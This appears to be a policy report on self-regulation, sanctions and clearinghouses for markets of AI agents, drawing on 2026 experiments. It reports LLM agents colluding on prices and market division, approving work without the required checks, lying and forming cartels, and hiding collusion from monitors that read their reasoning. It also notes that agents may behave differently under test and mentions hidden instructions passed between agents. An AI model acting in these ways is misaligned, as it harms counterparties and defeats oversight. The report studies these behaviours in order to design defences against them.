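- **Payment companies** can block a cheat across many marketplaces at once, but they see the money and not the promises that came before it. Ruan lists Visa, Stripe and Google among the backers of x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services automatically. Their support doesn't make them gatekeepers, since x402 payments can settle on a blockchain, where an operator may not need an account that any of them could close.
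- **Cloud companies** can shut down an agent that runs on their machines, but they usually know little about its deals. The operator can also move to another provider or use its own hardware.

Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate entrance to online services, with faster access than human visitors get. A marketplace could then require an ID there, and close the entrance in an emergency without locking people out. However, an agent can pretend to be a person and use the ordinary website. Chan and colleagues warned in early 2025 that agents might soon do this well enough to make separate entrances harder to introduce.

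None of these companies can do much about two agents that meet through a public directory, negotiate over a private channel and pay in cryptocurrency. An SRO can refuse to protect members who trade that way and can punish those it catches. If neither operator is a member, the victim has to rely on the courts and the police, who must first find out who ran the other agent.

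## Do rules and sanctions change how AI agents behave?

Fines sharply reduced collusion among AI agents in some simulated markets, while written bans often had little effect. The results vary widely between models, and in one experiment penalties had no visible effect on the agent that broke the most rules. Even if an SRO can threaten an operator's deposit, the operator still has to find a way to make its agents follow the rules.

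### A private regulator in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a private regulator could stop two firms from dividing a market between them. The experiment used a Cournot market, a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Each firm could make two products and was run by a language model instructed to maximize the firm's long-run profit. The models couldn't exchange messages, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits, and kept notes on their plans.

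If one firm makes nearly all of product A and the other nearly all of product B, each has a near-monopoly and can keep its price high, even without an agreement. The researchers measured how much each firm specialized and how far one firm dominated each product. They compared both measures with the competitive outcome, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output, and rated each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). For example, if the firms would have split a product evenly under competition, one firm making about 95% of it was enough for a severe rating.

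The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition:

- With no governance, firms had only their instructions to maximize profit.
- With a written ban, their prompts also prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored.
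- With enforced sanctions, a program checked the firms' output every round and could warn, fine or suspend them. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Each firm saw its status every round and could regain good standing by spreading its output across both products.

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
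| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban lowered the average score for pairs of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced sanctions lowered the score for all six pairs.

The fines deter collusion when the expected fine exceeds the gain, which is the earlier condition for obedience, p × V > G. Suppose a firm earns $1,600 a round by dividing the market and $1,200 by competing. A 35% fine on the $1,600 costs it $560, more than the $400 it gained. If the program caught only half of such rounds, the expected fine would be $280 and collusion would be profitable. The program would have to catch more than about 71% of them to make collusion unprofitable.

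The threat of sanctions alone was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs. In total, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times.

These results may overstate what fines can do. The program penalized specialization and dominance, which were also the study's measures of collusion, so firms could have improved their scores by staying under the program's limits while still holding back output. Total profits were 16% lower than with no governance, but the fines themselves probably account for some of that drop. The program's notices also told firms to "diversify across commodities", and this advice may have caused some of the change in behavior, but no condition tested it without the fines.

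### What does a fine mean to an agent that owns nothing?

An agent has no savings to protect, so a fine can change its behavior only indirectly. The fine may appear in the agent's prompt, the developer may use it in training, or the operator may respond to the cost.

A fine can change an agent's behavior through its prompt even if the agent doesn't know it is being fined. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had pairs of agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds in a market where the competitive price was about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. GPT-4 and the simpler pricing algorithms described earlier had already reached prices above the competitive level in this kind of market.

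Garra's agents charged $1.73 on average when their prompt stressed profitability. A warning that the market was under surveillance cut the average to $1.58. Deducting damages from the profits of firms that overcharged, without a warning, cut it to $1.51. The agents saw only that high prices earned them less, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had worked out why. With only seven runs per condition, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

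*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a much weaker effect in the same market. Agents built on a small DeepSeek reasoning model charged $1.67 with no regulator and $1.64 when another copy of the model acted as a "warden" and set fines. That difference could easily be chance. The warden's fines were only a few percent of profits, whereas those in *Institutional AI* started at 35% of a round's profit. The smaller fines may explain much of the difference between the two papers' results, though the warden may also have been worse at spotting collusion.

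Telling the small model to avoid collusion backfired. Its average price rose to $1.90, and the firms earned less because they often priced irrationally. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, so written bans may become more useful as models improve.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested newer models on a different kind of collusion. Two agents checked each other's work, and the rules let them approve it only after reading a complete log. The log never fit into the short messages they could send, so they should have rejected everything. But they earned 10 points for each correct verdict, and the work was usually good, so many pairs started approving it anyway. Cahyono saved the histories of 15 such pairs for each model and resumed them with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents still approved:

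| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the broken rule | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 10-point penalty canceled the usual reward for approving but didn't make approving a net loss, so the agents had only a weak reason to stop. The same penalty worked far better on GPT-6-Luna when a message explained it. An SRO that fines an operator should therefore state exactly what the operator's agent did wrong, in a form the operator can pass on to the agent.

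Replacing one member of a colluding pair stopped collusion less often than wiping both members' memories. When collusion was still rewarded, half of the GPT-6-Luna pairs with one new member were colluding again within five rounds, compared with 2 of 15 pairs in which both members were new. Expelling one colluder may therefore fail if the other keeps its memory and collusion is still rewarded.

Fixing the cause by letting the agents send complete logs worked best. After Cahyono made this change, the agents approved only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. An SRO should check whether its own rules encourage collusion, as the NASD's limit on spreads did.

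A fine could also affect an agent through training. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest using records of warnings and fines to retrain models, but they haven't tested this. There is some evidence that training can change how agents behave in a market. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a business simulation in which Claude agents lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help Claude withstand hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared in a later model trained without it. Operators usually can't retrain a developer's model in this way, so an SRO of operators would need the developer's help.

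The most direct way to change an agent's behavior is through its operator. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes that every penalty should fall on the person or company that owns the agent. An operator that has to pay can rewrite the agent's instructions, clear its memory, switch to another model or shut the agent down. The market experiments above had no operator who could do any of this, so they may understate how much fines would change agents' behavior in practice.

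*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) shows that sanctions can fail to deter an AI agent when its instructions stay the same. Ten agents built on a Grok model were placed in a simulated town, where they could work, vote, steal from one another or attack one another. One agent, Anchor, was instructed to create conflict. In one of the studies, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and sanctioned agents typically committed another crime one simulated hour later. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it had been told to create. An operator could probably have changed Anchor's behavior more by rewriting its instructions.

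The other nine agents may have responded to stronger enforcement. They committed 28 crimes when a report often depended on witnesses, and 11 when a signed record of every action made proof certain. But the researchers also told the second group that proof was certain, so being told this may have affected their behavior as much as the record did.

### Will agents pay to punish free riders?

Members of a club may have to use their own resources to enforce its rules. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether agents would do this in a public-goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group. With all seven agents in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed,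 so it earned most by contributing nothing and taking its share of what the others put in.

The agents also chose between two groups each round. In one of them, members could spend a token to give another member one token or to take away three. The results for some of the models, alongside those of people in an earlier experiment, were:

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
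|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Agents built on Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished anyone, so their cooperation is weak evidence that punishment works on agents. Agents built on models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini, generally contributed less, and some explained that giving nothing would earn them the most.

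Later public-goods experiments found mixed effects from punishment. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that the option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models it could compare, and that contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size, partly because agents often punished the more generous contributors. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), by contrast, agents punished one another in every run, and contributions stayed higher even after the punishment stopped. Ruan and Zhang also cite a 2025 experiment in which agents managed a shared resource perfectly when they could make agreements and punish breaches, but failed when they could only talk.

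Agents that have to pay to punish others may also leave punishment to someone else. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight arrangements in a market where 18 agents built on DeepSeek-V3 traded goods for 200 rounds. In one, an agent could spend one unit of its earnings to reduce another agent's by three. Honest agents earned 685 units each in total under this arrangement, the lowest of the eight, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk. They were already doing worse in the first 50 rounds, before the researchers added agents programmed to cheat. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, but the result favors paid enforcement staff, like FINRA's, over punishment by fellow members.

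### Do agents report one another?

An SRO that can't see every deal depends partly on complaints. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, agents reported only about a third of crimes, even when they could do so from anywhere. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if a report was proven. Even if every report were proven, a one-in-three chance of being reported would make the expected penalty about 69 points, less than the gain. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of cases for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. Reporting was also risky, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

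Ng and Shen tested a complaints court that charged agents one unit to file and awarded three units to victims whose complaints succeeded. The award more than covered the cost of complaining, as Milgrom and colleagues' model requires, but agents rarely used the court. Ng and Shen attribute the low use to the filing fee and the fine agents faced if their complaints were invalid.

Anderson reviewed real incidents, including two made public in August 2026, in which groups of agents coordinated in harmful ways, and found no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop its group. The agents that joined may have been misbehaving already, so others might act differently. Anderson also warns that when one copy of a model goes wrong, other copies are likely to do the same, and recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another model family.

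Complaints did not help victims when the body that received them was corrupt. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their agents among three organizations and had one run the platform. When they programmed that organization to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and rejected all 42 complaints. It also upheld all 55 false reports it had filed against other organizations' agents. The victims kept complaining, but no agent proposed expelling the cheating organization's agents.

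The same cheats failed when each organization could check every action against a shared record. The researchers designed the record system, so they had an interest in its success, but they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

### How far do the results carry to real markets?

These simulated markets had two to 34 agents, and a real one could have thousands. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents collude in pricing, auctions and market division, but that they collude less when they differ from one another. But in *Institutional AI*, mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, so an SRO can't count on a variety of models to prevent collusion. *Collusion Risks* adds that real markets may make collusion easier, because firms often face the same rivals for years and can predict demand.

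Ng and Shen adapted the regulator from *Institutional AI* to their trading market, where the main problem was agents that took goods without delivering their own. With the regulator, honest agents earned 1,288 units, only 7% more than when agents could only talk to each other. The fines couldn't reform the cheating agents, which Ng and Shen had programmed never to change. A mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade raised earnings by 29%.

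Collusion would also be much harder to detect in practice. The program in *Institutional AI* had data on every firm's output, and the researchers could calculate the competitive outcome because they had written the demand formula. A real SRO would know neither demand nor each supplier's costs, so it could miss collusion or fine honest suppliers. Reading the agents' reasoning might not help. *Collusion Risks* adjusted a model's internal activity to move its prices from nearly competitive to highly collusive, and other AI models that read its written reasoning couldn't tell the difference.

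The firms in *Institutional AI* also knew which patterns the program was looking for. A real operator could then keep its agents just inside the limits, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Garra's hidden deductions avoid this problem, but an SRO could hardly fine members in secret, because they need to know the charges to defend themselves. It could instead publish a broad rule, like the New York exchange's deliberately vague ones, and keep its detection methods private.

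Agents may also behave differently if they recognize a test. An agent might obey because it expects someone to check, or break rules because it treats the simulation as a game, so tests could overstate or understate how well agents follow rules. *Collusion Risks* proposes that agents pass a behavioral test before they make market decisions. The test scenarios would stay off the public internet and change often. An SRO could require such a test for admission, then compare each agent's results with its conduct in real deals.

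## Could a clearinghouse stand behind transactions between AI agents?

In Ng and Shen's simulated market, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade raised honest agents' earnings more than a regulator that fined cheats did. A clearinghouse could offer the same guarantee with real money, and could probably cover simple purchases, since card networks already do something similar for human shoppers. But many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model could produce more claims at once than an ordinary guarantee fund could pay.

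### Three proposals

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that people should have agents that work only for them, not for companies such as Amazon or Google. These agents would often deal with one another directly, with no platform to police them. Their users couldn't be sure that two agents weren't colluding, or that one hadn't manipulated the other. Regulating billions of tiny transactions directly would be impractical, so the paper proposes digital clearinghouses. These would be independent, secure servers that agents' deals would pass through, much as online payments pass through payment systems.

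Such a clearinghouse could check agents' credentials before letting them trade, look for fraud and collusion, and stop agents from slipping hidden instructions to each other. It would also watch for harm to outsiders and give victims a way to seek redress. Users could add their own conditions, such as dealing only with agents about as capable as theirs. However, Kapoor and colleagues mention no guarantee fund, so a victim could win a claim against a supplier that could not pay.

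Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, are more concerned with protecting the rest of the economy. They call the markets where agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy" and ask how separate it should be. If money and goods move freely in and out of it, something like the 2010 flash crash could start among agents and spread. A separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, would be a partial barrier. Each user's agent could receive the same amount of this currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time, though more capable agents might still bid more skillfully.

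The paper also describes how a marketplace could give a seller's agent a digitally signed certificate of its completed deals, and a buyer's agent would check the signature. Regulators could revoke certificates and might ban deals with unregistered agents. A separate currency would limit how far losses could spread, but a clearinghouse would need money that can be spent outside the sandbox to compensate a supplier that had shipped real servers and not been paid.

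*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by an overlapping team, comes closer to proposing a guarantee. It considers the possibility that groups of specialized agents could together match human abilities across the board before any single AI system does. It proposes four layers of defense: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Under the market rules, an agent would have to place a bond in escrow before taking on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the victim or an insurance pool.

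The bond pays only after a finding of fault, which is often disputed, whereas a financial clearinghouse, such as one for wheat futures, pays when a member fails to pay, which is easy to establish. If an agent caused a loss without malice or negligence, the victim would get nothing from the bond and would need a pool that also covered honest mistakes.

### One purchase, from deposit to dispute

Suppose a clearinghouse combined these ideas and handled the server purchase described earlier. With invented amounts, the deal might go as follows:

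1. **Deposit.** The supplier posts a bond of $4,000, and the clearinghouse confirms which company is behind each agent.
2. **Agreement.** The two agents put the price, specifications and delivery date into a standard form. The buyer pays $10,000 into escrow.
3. **Delivery.** A carrier reports that the servers have arrived. If the buyer doesn't complain within ten days, a program releases the money to the supplier.
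4. **Dispute.** The buyer complains that the servers have half the promised memory. An AI judge compares the evidence with the agreed terms and decides that the supplier broke the contract. The servers go back, and the buyer gets its $10,000 back.
5. **Fault.** The buyer has also spent $2,500 renting other servers. An AI overseer decides that the supplier's agent was negligent, so the clearinghouse takes $2,500 from the bond to repay the buyer.

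The judge and the overseer both come from *Distributional AGI Safety*. An ordinary program can confirm that a payment arrived, but it can't assess whether complicated work is good enough. The paper therefore proposes an AI judge that gives a pass or fail verdict, which the program then carries out. A party to a dispute might try to manipulate the judge, so independent bodies would have to supply the judges and test them strictly.

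Even an honest AI judge can't physically inspect a server. If the buyer had removed the memory before complaining that it was missing, the judge would have two conflicting accounts and no way to choose between them. The Chicago Board of Trade avoided such disputes by making members who used its grain inspectors accept their findings. An independent inspector could check servers in the same way, but would cost too much for small orders. People would also have to hear some appeals. An SRO could provide a panel for this and make the AI judge's verdict final in cases worth less than, say, $500.

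The guarantee matters when the loss is larger than the bond. If the late servers had cost the buyer a $9,000 contract with a customer, the bond would cover $4,000 and leave $5,000 uncovered. The clearinghouse could pay the rest from a fund, but it would then be insuring losses that depend on the buyer's other business. It would probably have to exclude or cap such losses.

A clearinghouse for agents would also find it harder to complete a failed deal. Unlike a wheat contract, an unfinished software project has no exact replacement, and a promise to deliver servers doesn't cancel a promise to book a truck. The clearinghouse could still net the payments members owed one another, but if a member didn't deliver the work, it could usually offer only compensation. It would work better for standard goods such as computing time.

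### What card networks already do

Card networks already combine membership, liability rules and refunds. Visa writes rules for the banks and other financial institutions in its network. It refers cardholders who have a question about a payment to the bank that issued their card. Merchants join through their own bank, called an acquirer.

When a cardholder disputes a charge, the issuing bank decides whether to refund it and how to categorize the dispute. The cost normally passes through the acquirer to the merchant, which can contest it with evidence. If the merchant can't pay, the acquirer bears the loss, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight disputes. The acquirer therefore has a reason to check merchants and hold some of their money in reserve, much as a broker has a reason to check its customers.

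The networks also monitor conduct. In the United States and several other regions, Visa's monitoring program normally applies once a merchant's monthly fraud reports and disputes number at least 1,500 and equal at least 1.5% of its remote Visa sales. Disputes over agents' purchases count toward this total, even when the agent made the mistake.

Since 2025 the networks have extended these systems to agents. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 so that merchants could identify agents that intended to buy something. It also offers card credentials that each work for only one agent. According to Visa's *Security and Trust*, the company's network checks each purchase against the shopper's instructions, such as to buy certain shoes for no more than $100. Mastercard introduced similar credentials through its Agent Pay program.

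Visa (2026) announced that agents were making real purchases from European merchants by July 2026. The market was still small. Luke Gebb, an American Express executive, told Fortune (2026) in April that there had probably been "as many press releases" about such purchases as purchases.

### Who pays when a shopping agent gets it wrong?

When Visa launched its protocol, it had published no detailed guidance on disputes over agents' purchases, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* that Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026. According to Chargeflow, the October 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves.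 But Visa has not created a separate dispute procedure for agents or told banks how much weight to give this rule.

Mastercard's public rules on processing transactions don't mention agents at all, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's analysis. In practice, banks mostly apply rules written for human shoppers:

| What happened | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|
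| The cardholder denies authorizing a purchase that a verified agent made with network credentials | The cardholder's bank |
| The cardholder denies authorizing a purchase that an agent made by entering card details at an ordinary checkout | The merchant |
| The agent bought the wrong item, and the cardholder accepts that it was acting for them | The merchant, unless it can show that the order matched the instructions and the listing |
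| A registered agent departed from recorded instructions when using an American Express card | Not the cardholder, once a promised protection takes effect; American Express has not published how merchants will be treated |
| The agent paid in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar | Usually the buyer, who has no automatic right to reverse the payment |

The hardest disputes involve misread instructions. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* gives the example of an agent that books the wrong flight after a user tells it to spend "under $500 at travel merchants". The card is valid, the agent stays within the limit, and the merchant sells what the agent ordered. The card networks' public guides have no dispute category for this. The records Visa requires show what the agent ordered but not why it chose it.

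American consumer law may not help either. FBT Gibbons considers a shopper whose agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Federal rules protect people from unauthorized electronic transfers, but regulators haven't settled whether those rules apply to a shopper who authorized the agent.

American Express promised to go further in April 2026, saying it would protect cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's error. The company's *The next generation of commerce* sets out the preliminary terms. The agent must send American Express the customer's approved instructions, and the customer must first try to return the purchase. The protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges the customer directly incurred. But American Express may refuse a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

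American Express can offer this more easily than Visa because it deals directly with both buyer and seller, acting as card issuer, network and acquirer. It will still need evidence of what went wrong, and Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that merchants could choose to share the contents of an agent's shopping cart to help settle disputes.

Such a guarantee might bring in buyers who would otherwise stay away, as the clearinghouse in Le Havre did. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes a survey in which 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, and 50% said fraud protection would make them trust such purchases more. Worldpay processes payments, so it would benefit if more people used agents.

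The company that provides the agent is not liable for refunds under the networks' rules, although it may be best able to fix an agent that misreads orders. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa in November 2026. According to Chargeflow, OpenAI does not decide or pay for refunds under the wallet's terms unless the law requires it to. Visa can remove a provider from its agent program, but that is a harsh response to ordinary mistakes. An SRO could admit providers as members and require them to post bonds, so that they would pay for some of their agents' errors without having to leave the market.

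In June, Mastercard (2026) announced a service for agents that pay one another, sometimes only fractions of a cent. Mastercard promises "guaranteed settlement" across cards, bank accounts and stablecoins. That is close to half of what a clearinghouse would do, because it addresses whether the seller gets paid. Mastercard doesn't explain in the announcement who bears the loss if an agent buys the wrong thing or the seller's work is useless.

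Agentverse, a platform where agents can find and pay one another, had more than 36,000 registered agents in early 2026 and supported several kinds of payment. But it similarly lacked performance guarantees, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026).

The card networks also give reason to doubt Kapoor and colleagues' expectation that each clearinghouse would do one limited job and so would not become a powerful platform itself. Card networks identify agents, move money, write liability rules and penalize merchants with too many disputes. These jobs tend to go together, since whoever pays for failures wants to control who can trade. A clearinghouse that guaranteed agents' deals would have the same incentive, and it would need outside supervision if operators had no alternative to it.

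### One fault, sixty claims

Suppose a clearinghouse has 100 operators as members. Each has a 1% chance every year of a failure that costs others $1 million, and a $5 million fund backs the guarantee. If the failures are independent, losses exceed the fund only when six or more operators fail in the same year. This happens in about 0.05% of years, or once in roughly 1,900 years.

Now suppose that 60 of the operators use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the model makes all 60 fail together. The other 40 still fail independently.

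| | All failures independent | 60 operators fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of exhausting the fund in a year | About 0.05% | About 1% |
| Typical loss when that happens | $6 million | $60 million |

Each operator is as reliable as before, and the average loss hasn't changed, so a clearinghouse that checked its members one at a time would miss the danger. The fund would cover only $5 million of the $60 million. If the 40 surviving operators had to pay the remaining $55 million, each would owe almost $1.4 million, more than its own failure would have cost. Many would probably refuse to pay or go bankrupt.

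The flaw doesn't need to affect everyone. If it hit only six of the 60 operators, the loss would already exceed the fund.

Financial clearinghouses often have to hold enough resources to survive the default of their two largest members. In this example that would be $2 million, so the fund would easily meet the requirement. A clearinghouse for agents should instead treat all the operators that share a model as one large member and check whether it could survive all of them defaulting at once.

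The clearinghouse could prepare for that failure by requiring more margin, but each operator would have to post about $917,000 to reduce the remaining loss to $5 million. Members would then be paying in advance for nearly all of their own failures, so sharing risk would save them little. The clearinghouse could instead cap its guarantee at about $83,000 per operator, which would protect the fund but leave victims with most of their losses.

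The clearinghouse could also charge operators more for using a popular model. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes making agents pay for the costs they impose on others, for example with a fee for filling a shared database with repetitive material. Using a popular model also imposes a cost, because it increases the number of claims that could arrive together. To set the charge, the clearinghouse would need to know which model each agent runs on, including agents that operators buy ready-made. A charge based on the model's popularity would still understate the risk, because the comparison cited by Reid and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes.

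The same paper proposes circuit breakers that would first slow particular agents or raise their transaction costs, then pause all nonessential activity if the danger grew. Acting quickly would help if the 60 failures happened one at a time over several weeks, because the clearinghouse could spot the pattern and block new deals by agents on that model. It could do little if a faulty update caused them all in the same minute.

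### Why prices are easier to judge than conduct

A clearinghouse for wheat can set margin from past prices. If wheat moved against a trader by more than five cents a bushel on only 1% of days, a $250 deposit on a 5,000-bushel contract would have covered the loss on the other 99%. The method can fail, as it did at Nasdaq Clearing in 2018, but it uses years of daily prices for the same product.

Nobody has a comparable record of how agents behave. Few deals between agents have taken place, and it takes many to measure the rate of serious failures because they should be rare. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000 deals, the clearinghouse would need to see about 30,000 deals in a row without a failure. If the developer updated the model after the first 10,000, those deals might be weak evidence of how the new version behaves.

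Pooling members' records would help much more with ordinary mistakes than with shared ones. If 60 operators run the same model for a year, they provide 60 years of evidence about their own instructions and software, but only about one year of evidence about a flaw that would affect all of them at once.

Operators can also choose how their agents behave, whereas most traders can't choose the price of wheat. If the clearinghouse required less margin from an operator after a year of good conduct, the operator would have less to lose by cheating the next year. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a good reputation can make cheating more profitable. Lowering the margin would add to that temptation.

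Until better records exist, the clearinghouse can base margin on the largest possible loss rather than its probability. If $10,000 worth of servers never arrives, the buyer can lose at most $10,000, provided the rules exclude knock-on losses. Holding the payment in escrow covers that loss without any forecast.

The drawback is that if each of the 100 operators had to cover its own possible $1 million failure in full, they would tie up $100 million, compared with $5 million in the shared fund. The clearinghouse could gradually lower these deposits for types of deals that rarely went wrong. It could identify those types sooner if marketplaces reported failures to a common database, as *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends.

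### Insurance and the losses money can't repair

A guarantee works best when a loss has a clear price and the victim can buy a replacement, as with goods that never arrive, duplicate orders and many cases of overspending. It doesn't cover a poor bargain, because if a supplier's agent negotiates better than the buyer's, the buyer pays too much but nobody has broken a promise.

Other losses, such as leaks of confidential data, have no obvious price. An agent that deletes the only copy of a company's research data may destroy something that no payment can replace. A fund could pay a fixed amount, but operators would still need to prevent such losses. They could limit which files an agent can open, check incoming messages for hidden instructions, and have a person approve actions that can't be undone.

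Insurance could bring in money from outside the membership and control who gets to trade. Under the proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*, insurers would charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate safeguards, and a market could require insurance for entry.

American Express's planned protection works much like an insurance policy, with limits on unregistered agents and vague requests, which are risks the company would rather avoid. The company also reserves the right to suspend or limit agents' purchases at any time. That would help it contain a fault in a popular agent, but customers might lose access to the service just when many agents were failing.

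Shared models would also make insurance expensive. In the example with 100 operators, the average loss is $10,000 per operator each year. Suppose an insurer must hold enough money to pay the largest likely claims, and its investors want a 10% annual return on that money. If operators failed independently, $5 million would usually be enough, so each operator would pay $15,000 a year, with $10,000 covering average losses and $5,000 going to investors. If 60 operators could fail together, the insurer would need another $55 million, which would cost an extra $5.5 million a year, or $55,000 per operator.

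An insurer that also covered unrelated risks, such as storms, could back several kinds of policy with the same money and so charge less. But if the 60 operators on the shared model had to pay the full extra cost, each would owe about $92,000 more a year. Many would then have good reason to switch to a less common model, if it was nearly as capable and didn't make the same mistakes.

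## Would a self-regulatory organization of AI developers reach agents?

An SRO of AI developers could fix flaws in the models that many agents share, which operators can't do. But it would affect agents' dealings with one another only indirectly. The main American proposals of 2026 would have such a body set standards for advanced models and check the models before release. None of the proposals would have the body admit operators, monitor their deals or settle their disputes.

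### The proposals of 2026

A developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and may lose customers to rivals. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), then a Harvard law student, proposed in April that Congress solve this problem by requiring every leading developer to join one body with binding rules. Thomas wanted to build it from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that every major developer except xAI had joined. For example, if a model scored above a set level on the forum's biological risk test, its developer would have to run further tests before release. The forum could fine a developer that skipped them and suspend the model.

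In June, Google took up the idea in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper that links to Thomas's article. Each developer of a "frontier" (most advanced) model would publish its own safety framework and hire auditors every year to check its compliance. The auditors would report confidentially to the new body. Once the body had adopted technical standards, auditors could also start testing the models.

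Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, every frontier model would later have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough.

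Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. According to Claims Journal's reprint, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), developers wanted more predictable treatment. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two best models, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. The plan would give Wall Street firms, which worried about cyberattacks, a role in setting standards. The regulator's funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were still unclear.

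At the end of July, Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) filled in many details that others had left open and changed several of his earlier ones. The table leaves out the Bessent plan because so little of it is public.

| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Thomas, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers above thresholds such as computing power and revenue | Developers of frontier models | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | US developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
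| Board | One seat per developer, plus independent directors | Industry and independent directors | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Elected industry governors, outnumbered by independent ones |
| Funding | Fees from developers | Industry | Mostly industry | A levy on companies that supply computing power |
| Supervisor | A new agency | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, but no agency named | An agency built from the government's AI testing center |
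| Penalties | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating | None specified | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Extra tests and monitoring by the body; suspensions and large fines by the agency |
| Open-weight models | No separate rule | No separate rule | Same review as other frontier models | Only models on a government list, with duties for companies that deploy them |

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do. Google and Thomas accept it only as a starting point. Google would let either the body or NIST write a better test. Thomas would leave the threshold to the supervisor, because existing members would have an interest in choosing who else must follow the rules and who may vote on them.

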